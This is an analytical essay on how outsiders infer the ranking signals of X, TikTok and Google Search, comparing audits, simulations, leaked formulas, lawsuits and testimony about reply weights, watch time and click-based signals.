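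X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and to demote posts that expressed caring or concern for nature. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had written that engagement-driven feeds emphasise individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. The 2024 feeds did favour the group of values that includes novelty, but less than the group that includes tradition (coefficients of 0.034 and 0.133, respectively).

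Finally, the team calculated rank correlations between participants' own values and the values X amplified, and did the same for the posts participants followed, liked, reposted and replied to. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with participants' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
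| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, replication study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values they thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to promote the posts that least reflected those values. The tendency was weak, with a correlation of −0.150 for the whole sample. For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero and changed sign in the replication. The general finding fits earlier work on Twitter by Milli and co-authors. Their participants only slightly preferred the ranked timeline to the chronological one, although Twitter's internal tests showed that ranking kept people on the platform longer.

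Epstein and colleagues appear to have compared everyone with a single set of amplification figures, estimated from all the feeds together. If so, the gap between the parties doesn't show that X treated Democrats and Republicans differently. A feed that favours tradition over caring will suit someone who puts tradition first and caring last, and clash with someone who does the opposite, even if X makes the same selection for both.

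### Did replies cause the mismatch?

Participants liked and reposted content that matched their values. Their replies matched those values much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against them. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the feed results from a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, X treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts, and they reply again. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the team cited Twitter's 2023 documentation as giving them up to 27 times the weight of likes.

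Replies could still have a large effect, even at 6.8% of interactions. If we treat the other 93.2% as likes, replies contribute 0.068 × 27 = 1.84 to the weighted total and likes contribute 0.93, so replies account for about two thirds of it. This assumes that X still used the 2023 weight in autumn 2024, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

The evidence that replies had this effect is weak. The team recorded participants' own engagement for only 24 hours and collected 961 interactions from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to these interactions, only about 65 were replies, and the team had to use them to estimate how 19 values relate to replying in two parties. A few argumentative participants could have shaped the result.

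The correlations don't fit the explanation very well either. The values X amplified correlated more negatively with Democrats' own values (−0.229) than Democrats' replies did (−0.070). The correlation for a mixture isn't a simple average of the separate correlations, but a mixture of likes, reposts and replies would be unlikely to push the feed further from people's values than replies alone. For Republicans, the correlations for likes, reposts and replies were all positive, yet the values X amplified had almost no relation to their own.

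Something else probably contributed to the party gap, and posts' general popularity is a good candidate. Epstein and colleagues also looked at the total likes, reposts and replies each post received from everyone on X. The values associated with these totals matched participants' values less well than participants' own likes and reposts did, and they matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If X promotes generally popular posts, it could produce the gap without learning anything from Democrats' arguments.

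Epstein and colleagues say the feedback loop is possible but needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says the party gap might arise because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with.

Some coverage was less careful. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study found the opposite for likes and reposts. News headlines described the subject as "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), but the team had measured values.

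### Nikita Bier's statement

The paper came out on 17 August 2026. The next day Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X that the "largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". He said the company had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. In July the company had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

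Bier was in a good position to know. Less than two weeks earlier, he had announced that he was stepping down and staying on as an adviser, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026). He therefore still had a reason to make X look good, so his admission about the past is more credible than his claim that X had fixed the problem.

An insider apparently confirmed an outside inference within a day, but this was not a blind test. Epstein and colleagues took the large reply weight from what Twitter had published in March 2023 rather than inferring it from the feeds. X had also published newer weights four days before the paper came out. And Bier was responding to the study, so he may have borrowed its explanation.

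Twitter's own documents confirm the study's claim that the platform's ranking formula rewarded predicted replies, though the team deserves no credit for predicting this. Bier's statement supports the claim that replies to infuriating posts led X to show people more such posts. It doesn't fully confirm the claim, because he didn't say when this began and the study's data came from almost two years earlier. The claim that replies explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans remains untested, since Bier didn't mention parties.

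Bier's description of the remedy doesn't quite match the published code. In the August weights, a predicted reply normally counts 5, but it counts 20 if the post's author and the viewer follow each other. That is 15 points more, or four times as much, rather than the fifteen times he described. He may have confused addition with multiplication, or the live setting may have been different.

His explanation began "This is no longer true", but that can't mean X had stopped favouring replies, because in the August weights a predicted reply to a stranger's post still counted ten times as much as a predicted like. The boost instead raises friends' posts above strangers' posts. For example, an inflammatory post by a stranger with a 1% chance of a reply gets 0.05 from the reply term. A friend's post with a 0.4% chance got 0.02 without the boost and gets 0.08 with it, so it overtakes the stranger's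 post. A user with few mutual follows would notice little difference, and the boost would also help friends who post ragebait.

Bier had explained the change differently in July. Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they’re fixing it)* quotes a report that he blamed "missing" data about posts from people whom users follow back. That suggests the company was repairing a fault, while the August statement describes correcting a side effect it knew about. The two explanations could both be true, but only the August one supports the study.

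No published figures support the claim that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, and an Engadget reporter wrote in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that their own feed suggested otherwise. X didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment. In one user's count, reported in the LessWrong post *Twitter thoughts for you*, accounts the user followed made up 37% of the first 300 items after the change, up from 27%.

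The share from all other accounts therefore fell from 73% to 63%, a drop of about 14%. If ragebait made up a constant fraction of posts from those accounts, it would also have fallen by 14%, far less than the roughly 90% implied by an order of magnitude. This is weak evidence against Bier's claim, because it covers one person's feed and the boost may have displaced the worst posts first. A better test would compare the same people's feeds before and after July and have readers rate the posts. If X changed little else at the same time, that test could also help separate the effect of a weight from that of users' habits.

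### A ranker rebuilt from published code

In September 2026, Li and Gao started with X's published ranking formula rather than inferring one from feeds. They built a model to supply the formula's predictions and simulated what would happen if the weights changed. The simulation let them vary one weight while keeping everything else the same, which no outside audit can do on X.

Li and Gao's model uses the same type of neural network as Twitter's 2023 ranker. They trained it on about a million posts from a collection of 40.3 million about the 2024 US election. The model uses 18 facts about a post's author, text and timing to predict replies, retweets, likes and quotes. To score the post, they weight the first three predictions by Twitter's revised 2023 values. They chose a weight of 2 for quotes, which the 2023 formula didn't include. The simulation then gives each post exposure in proportion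 to its score and randomly generates the reactions.

Li and Gao wanted to explain the spread of posts that link to unreliable sites. Among posts with the same total engagement, those linking to unreliable sites got fewer replies and more retweets than those linking to mainstream news. Halving the reply weight therefore moved exposure slightly towards the unreliable sites. Of 2,083 ways of dividing the weights, 74% also moved exposure towards them. They got better results with a rule that cuts a post's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. This rule reduced the unreliable posts' share of exposure by about 3% to 8%, depending on how strict it was.

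Li and Gao regard replies as a sign of thought, since writing one takes more effort than clicking "like", while Bier regarded angry replies as the main source of ragebait. Both may be right about different posts. A large reply weight could hold back a dubious link that people share without comment, but also promote an insult that draws hundreds of retorts. Li and Gao found a similar limit to the proposed rule. It would demote posts with a Community Note, which users had usually attached because the post was misleading, slightly less than similar posts, because the noted posts relied less on likes and retweets.

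They also tried X's August 2026 weights, in which a reply counts for much less. The new order of posts had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one, and the exposure of unreliable sites didn't change significantly. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, only about 3 in every 100 pairs of posts would swap places. Of the 2,083 weightings, 1,489 kept a correlation of at least 0.95 with the published order. An auditor with exact predictions could still use the few pairs that swap to tell these formulas apart, but this would be very difficult with rough estimates.

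The same problem limits what the simulation can confirm about X. Li and Gao compared its output with how often X had actually shown 18,884 posts. Unreliable sites got 22.1% of the exposure in the simulation and 20.6% on X. That is a good match, but a simulation with the August 2026 weights would probably have matched about as well, so this doesn't show that X was still using the 2023 weights in 2024.

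The finding that the new weights change so little depends heavily on the model's predictions, which look very different from the probabilities in X's formula. X's formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will reply, while the model seems to predict whether a post will get any reply from anyone. On average, the model gives posts that link to mainstream news a 28% chance of a reply. About 22% of posts that started a conversation got at least one reply, but the full collection had only 3.81 replies for every 2,108 times a post was shown, or 0.18%. The table shows how much this difference affects the share of the score that comes from replies.

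| Source of the probabilities | Reply | Like | Replies' share of score, 2023 weights | Replies' share of score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt model, posts linking to mainstream news | 28% | 47% | 83% | 56% |
| Average each time a post was shown | 0.18% | 1.9% | 64% | 38% |

When the score is calculated from the model's predictions, replies supply most of it under both sets of weights, which helps explain why the order barely changes. If the averages from the data are used instead, replies dominate under the 2023 weights but count for about as much as likes under the new ones. X's real change may therefore have reordered feeds more than the simulation did. The averages can't show how much more, because the order depends on how the probabilities vary from post to post.

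Li and Gao say that their model is a reconstruction trained on far less data than X's, and that a full-scale ranker could behave differently. Their main results kept the same direction when they tried other designs and more training data. But none of these versions includes the reader's past behaviour, so Li and Gao can't apply X's bonus for replies between mutual follows, or test whether a person who argues with opponents then sees more of their posts.

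## How did outside inferences about TikTok and Google Search fare?

An outsider who can't see a ranking formula can still change how an account behaves and watch what happens to the results. The Wall Street Journal did this with TikTok in 2021, and search-marketing specialists were doing it with Google by 2014. Internal evidence about the signal each group had tested came out later.

### The Wall Street Journal's test accounts

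For an investigation published in July 2021, the Journal ran about 100 automated TikTok accounts. According to Tubefilter (2021), TikTok received only a location and a birthdate for each account. The journalists assigned each account interests, such as astrology, dance or extreme sports, but never entered them in the app. According to 9to5Mac, software checked each video for hashtags or images related to the account's interests. The account watched matching videos, rewatched some of them, and swiped past the rest.

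TikTok started the journalists' accounts on popular videos and identified most of their interests in less than two hours. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the journalists concluded that TikTok gave the most weight to how long an account watched a video and whether it rewatched or paused.

The experiment is good evidence that TikTok can learn an interest from watching alone, but poor evidence that watching counts for more than liking, because there are no likes, comments or follows in the descriptions of the method. To compare the two, the Journal would have needed some accounts that liked matching videos without lingering on them and others that did the reverse. Boeker and Urman did vary several signals in their audit, and found that following an account influenced the feed most.

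TikTok had also told the public that it used signals such as watching a video to the end, so the Journal deserves little credit for finding that watch time mattered. It deserves more credit for finding how quickly TikTok could learn from watch time.

According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, a TikTok spokesperson objected that the experiment "isn't representative of real user behavior" because people have diverse interests. This does little to undermine the finding on watch time, since a system that responds to an automated account's viewing will presumably respond to a person's. It is a better objection to the Journal's claim that TikTok drives users into ever narrower content. One account with a general interest in politics ended up with videos about election conspiracies and QAnon. If the software treated every political video as a match,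 the account would have kept watching where many people would have swiped away.

### The leaked formula

In December 2021, the New York Times columnist Ben Smith reported on "TikTok Algo 101", an internal document from TikTok's engineers in Beijing. TikTok confirmed to the Times that it was genuine and said its purpose was to explain the system to less technical employees, according to Gizmodo, which reproduced the document's equation:

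score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is how long the system expects the user to watch, and each V is a weight. According to the document, the equation was "highly simplified" but the real one followed the same logic.

Playing time has its own term in the formula, which bears out the claim that it matters. The claim that it matters most is harder to check, because the published equation gives no numbers for the weights. Here is an invented example:

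| Prediction for one user | Dance clip | Repair video |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 3% |
| Probability of a comment | 1% | 1% |
| Expected playing time | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Probability of playing it at all | 90% | 90% |

The repair video gains 12 × V(playtime) from its longer playing time, and the dance clip gains 0.07 × V(like) from its extra likes. The repair video therefore ranks first if a like is worth less than about 171 seconds of watching (12 ÷ 0.07). TikTok could have set the weights to rank either video first without changing the published equation.

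The Journal's accounts also tested what TikTok's models learn from viewing history, not the weights. Even if the weight on playtime, V(playtime), were zero, an account that lingered on dog videos could still get more of them. So this document can't be used to test the Journal's conclusion that watch time was the main signal.

The document was more informative about what TikTok wanted. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists four goals for the algorithm: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". Gizmodo quotes other parts of the document, which say the "ultimate goal" is to add daily active users and that the system optimises for retention (whether people come back) and time spent. The Journal's accounts had shown that TikTok responded to watch time, but they couldn't have shown that managers wanted people to spend longer in the app, because a service that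 wanted only to find out what people enjoy might use the same signal.

TikTok's engineers also knew that a feed full of similar videos could drive people away. According to Popular Science, they proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags. This complicates the idea that TikTok's formula simply pushes people into narrower content, though it was only a proposal. According to FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, found that it gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions and called the design "traditional stuff".

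### What the state lawsuits added

More internal material became public in October 2024, when a group of US states sued TikTok over harm to young people. Kentucky redacted parts of its complaint so poorly that a radio station could copy and paste the hidden text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes about 30 pages of that text, mostly summaries of internal studies and messages.

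The material supports the leaked document's account of the company's goal. When TikTok tested a tool that prompted teenagers to limit their use, their average time in the app fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or about 1.4%. A project manager wrote that "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to increase daily users and retention. KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to the complaint, an executive approved the tool only on condition that it barely affected the company's "core metrics".

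The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that TikTok publicly denied designing its platform to maximise time spent.

The lawsuits also contain evidence on the Journal's finding that personalised feeds narrow quickly. TikTok staff had run test accounts, and one employee wrote that it took 20 minutes to "drop into" a negative filter bubble. Another internal document said it took users 30 minutes in one sitting. Both figures are shorter than the Journal's two hours, and TikTok's objection to automated accounts doesn't apply to the second, which is about users. But the employee had first followed several accounts that posted sad content, so the test can't isolate the effect of watch time. The three figures may also measure different things, since TikTok can detect an interest well before the feed becomes a bubble.

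State lawyers chose these quotations to win a case. TikTok's spokesman said that Kentucky had picked misleading quotes and taken outdated documents out of context. Readers can't check this without the full documents, but one example is a reason for some caution. The State of Hawai'i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) quotes "in TikTok's own words" that an advertising business "encourages optimization for time spent in the app" and creates incentives for companies to grow at their users' expense. The complaint's footnote cites two pages of the document, six pages apart, and the second phrase refers to "companies", so the writer may have been describing the whole industry.

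Some of the best-known material is about app design rather than ranking. The "coercive design tactics" that the Nebraska Attorney General highlights include infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. Any of these could keep people in the app even if it showed videos in random order.

### What the accounts could not have found

Kentucky's investigators also described an internal report that found "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in TikTok's main feed. They said TikTok then changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. The Journal sorted videos by topic and recorded only what TikTok showed its accounts, so it could not have detected that TikTok was showing some videos less often because of how the people in them looked.

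Even an audit that counted attractive faces would have had trouble detecting a special rule favoring them, because a system that learns from watch time will show more attractive people without such a rule if viewers linger on them.

Manual promotion raises the same problem. If an employee pushed a chosen video into many feeds, the Journal's accounts would have received it like any other recommendation. Reporters might have noticed that a video had nothing to do with an account's interests, but TikTok also shows people unfamiliar videos to vary the feed or to find out what they like, and the reporters couldn't have told which explanation applied.

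### Rand Fishkin's click test

Search specialists had long suspected that Google ranks a page higher when many searchers click on it. Rand Fishkin, an American search-marketing specialist, tested this on 30 April 2014. He described the test in *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google's Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected* (2014), which is on the website of his company, SparkToro.

One of his blog posts ranked seventh for a rarely used query at 6:03 pm Pacific time. He sent a tweet that led an estimated 175 to 250 people to search for the phrase and click on the post. By 9:01 pm it ranked first in the United States. Google sent the post 228 visits that day, compared with 7 the day before.

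Fishkin wrote that this wasn't enough evidence to be certain. The tweet could have led people to link to the post, and links also affect Google's rankings. The tweet also increased searches for the phrase, so the test changed at least two things at once. In a stronger test, volunteers would search for several dozen rare queries and all click on the same randomly chosen page for each one. If the chosen pages rose in the rankings and similar pages didn't, clicks would be the likely cause.

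Fishkin's one useful comparison was with six other countries, where the post ranked between sixth and ninth that evening. He guessed that it had risen only in the United States because most of the clicks came from there. New links would probably have helped it in the other countries too, but he didn't report its earlier positions there.

Other tests gave different results. Dejan Marketing told 1,500 paid workers to search for a commercially valuable phrase, search again with the name of a test site added, and then click on the site. The rankings didn't change. Fishkin repeated his test on stage and on Twitter. In a later SparkToro post, he complained that people explained away the positive results as special cases or bugs.

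### Google's position and the Navboost testimony

Google had publicly acknowledged studying clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Pre-2005 Use To Test Swapping Position 2 & 4 For Years* (2016) reports a talk in which Google's Paul Haahr described swapping the second and fourth results for a tiny share of searchers, from about 2001 to 2005, and looking at what they clicked. A company can use clicks to decide which version of its software to launch without using them to rank pages.

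In September 2023 Eric Lehman, who had worked at Google for 17 years, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. "Pretty much everyone knows we're using clicks in rankings," he said, according to *Former Googler* (2023). He described a debate over why Google tried to obscure this if everyone already knew.

Pandu Nayak, a senior Google search executive, gave more detail in his testimony that autumn. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reports that he called the Navboost system "one of the important signals". Navboost stores the clicks on queries from the past 13 months. The U.S. Department of Justice published notes of a call with Nayak that define Navboost as a measure of how often users click on a given document for a given query, separated by location and device type.

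The testimony confirms that Google uses clicks in ranking. The definition also fits Fishkin's guess about location, which is more impressive because that guess could easily have been wrong. But the testimony came nine years after his test. The account of Nayak's testimony refers to Navboost before 2017, so it existed in some form by then, but this doesn't show how it worked in 2014. Its 13-month memory also doesn't show whether new clicks could move a page within three hours, so something other than clicks may have lifted Fishkin's post that evening.

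Navboost's definition also suggests why Dejan Marketing found nothing. The workers clicked after their second search, which included the site's name, so Navboost would have counted those clicks towards that longer query. The original phrase would have gained searches but no clicks on the site. Many of the clicks came from India (283 on a typical day), so they might not have counted if the company was checking rankings in another country.

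The effect of added clicks also depends on how popular the query is. If a query gets 100,000 clicks a month, Navboost stores 1.3 million over 13 months, and another 228 would add less than 0.02%. For a query that almost nobody uses, 228 clicks could be most of the record. Two competent experimenters could therefore get opposite results by choosing different queries.

A narrower dispute concerns "pogosticking", when a searcher opens a page and quickly returns to the results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* points out that Google had long denied using this. Yet Justice Department notes describe a click signal that was "historically" how long a user stayed on a page before returning. That contradicts any claim that Google never measured this, but "historically" leaves open whether Google still measured it when it issued its denials.

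### Fields in the 2024 documentation

In 2024, internal documentation for a Google programming interface leaked. It listed fields, which are named places where software can store information about something, such as a page or website. Search specialists looked for fields that matched their theories.

A field's presence shows that someone at Google created a place for the information, but not that Google fills in the field, that the ranking system reads it, or that it has much effect. Suppose a field holds the number of clicks a page received last month. Google might use it to rank pages, detect fake traffic or produce statistics, or it might be left over from an abandoned experiment. The party labels in Twitter's 2023 code were similarly easy to misread.

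Whether a field contradicts one of Google's denials depends on what the company denied. A field for a certain kind of click would be strong evidence against a claim that Google doesn't record those clicks, but it wouldn't show that Google uses them in ranking. For Navboost, the case that clicks affect ranking rests on Nayak's testimony about what the system does. Without such testimony, a field's suggestive name is only a reason to test by experiment whether the data affects ranking.

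### Signals, weights and reasons

The Journal's test was better designed than Fishkin's. It used about 100 accounts and gave TikTok little to learn from except how they watched. Fishkin tested one page on one evening, and his result had several possible causes. But the claim he was testing was less settled. TikTok had already named watching to the end as a signal, whereas the role of clicks in Google Search was still disputed when Lehman testified.

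Neither test could measure a signal's weight, a limit shared by all attempts to infer weights from rankings, and the later disclosures didn't include any weights. Nayak's phrase "one of the important signals" is vague, and a signal's importance can change. Lehman testified that newer machine-learning systems were becoming more important than user data, so the same number of clicks might have moved a page less in 2023 than in 2014.

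The tests also couldn't show why the companies used these signals. Google might count clicks because they help it find the page people want, or because satisfied searchers come back and see more advertisements. Fishkin's post would have risen in either case. For TikTok, the leaked document and the lawsuits showed that the company wanted people to return and stay longer. Outsiders had suspected this, but they couldn't have confirmed it by running more test accounts.
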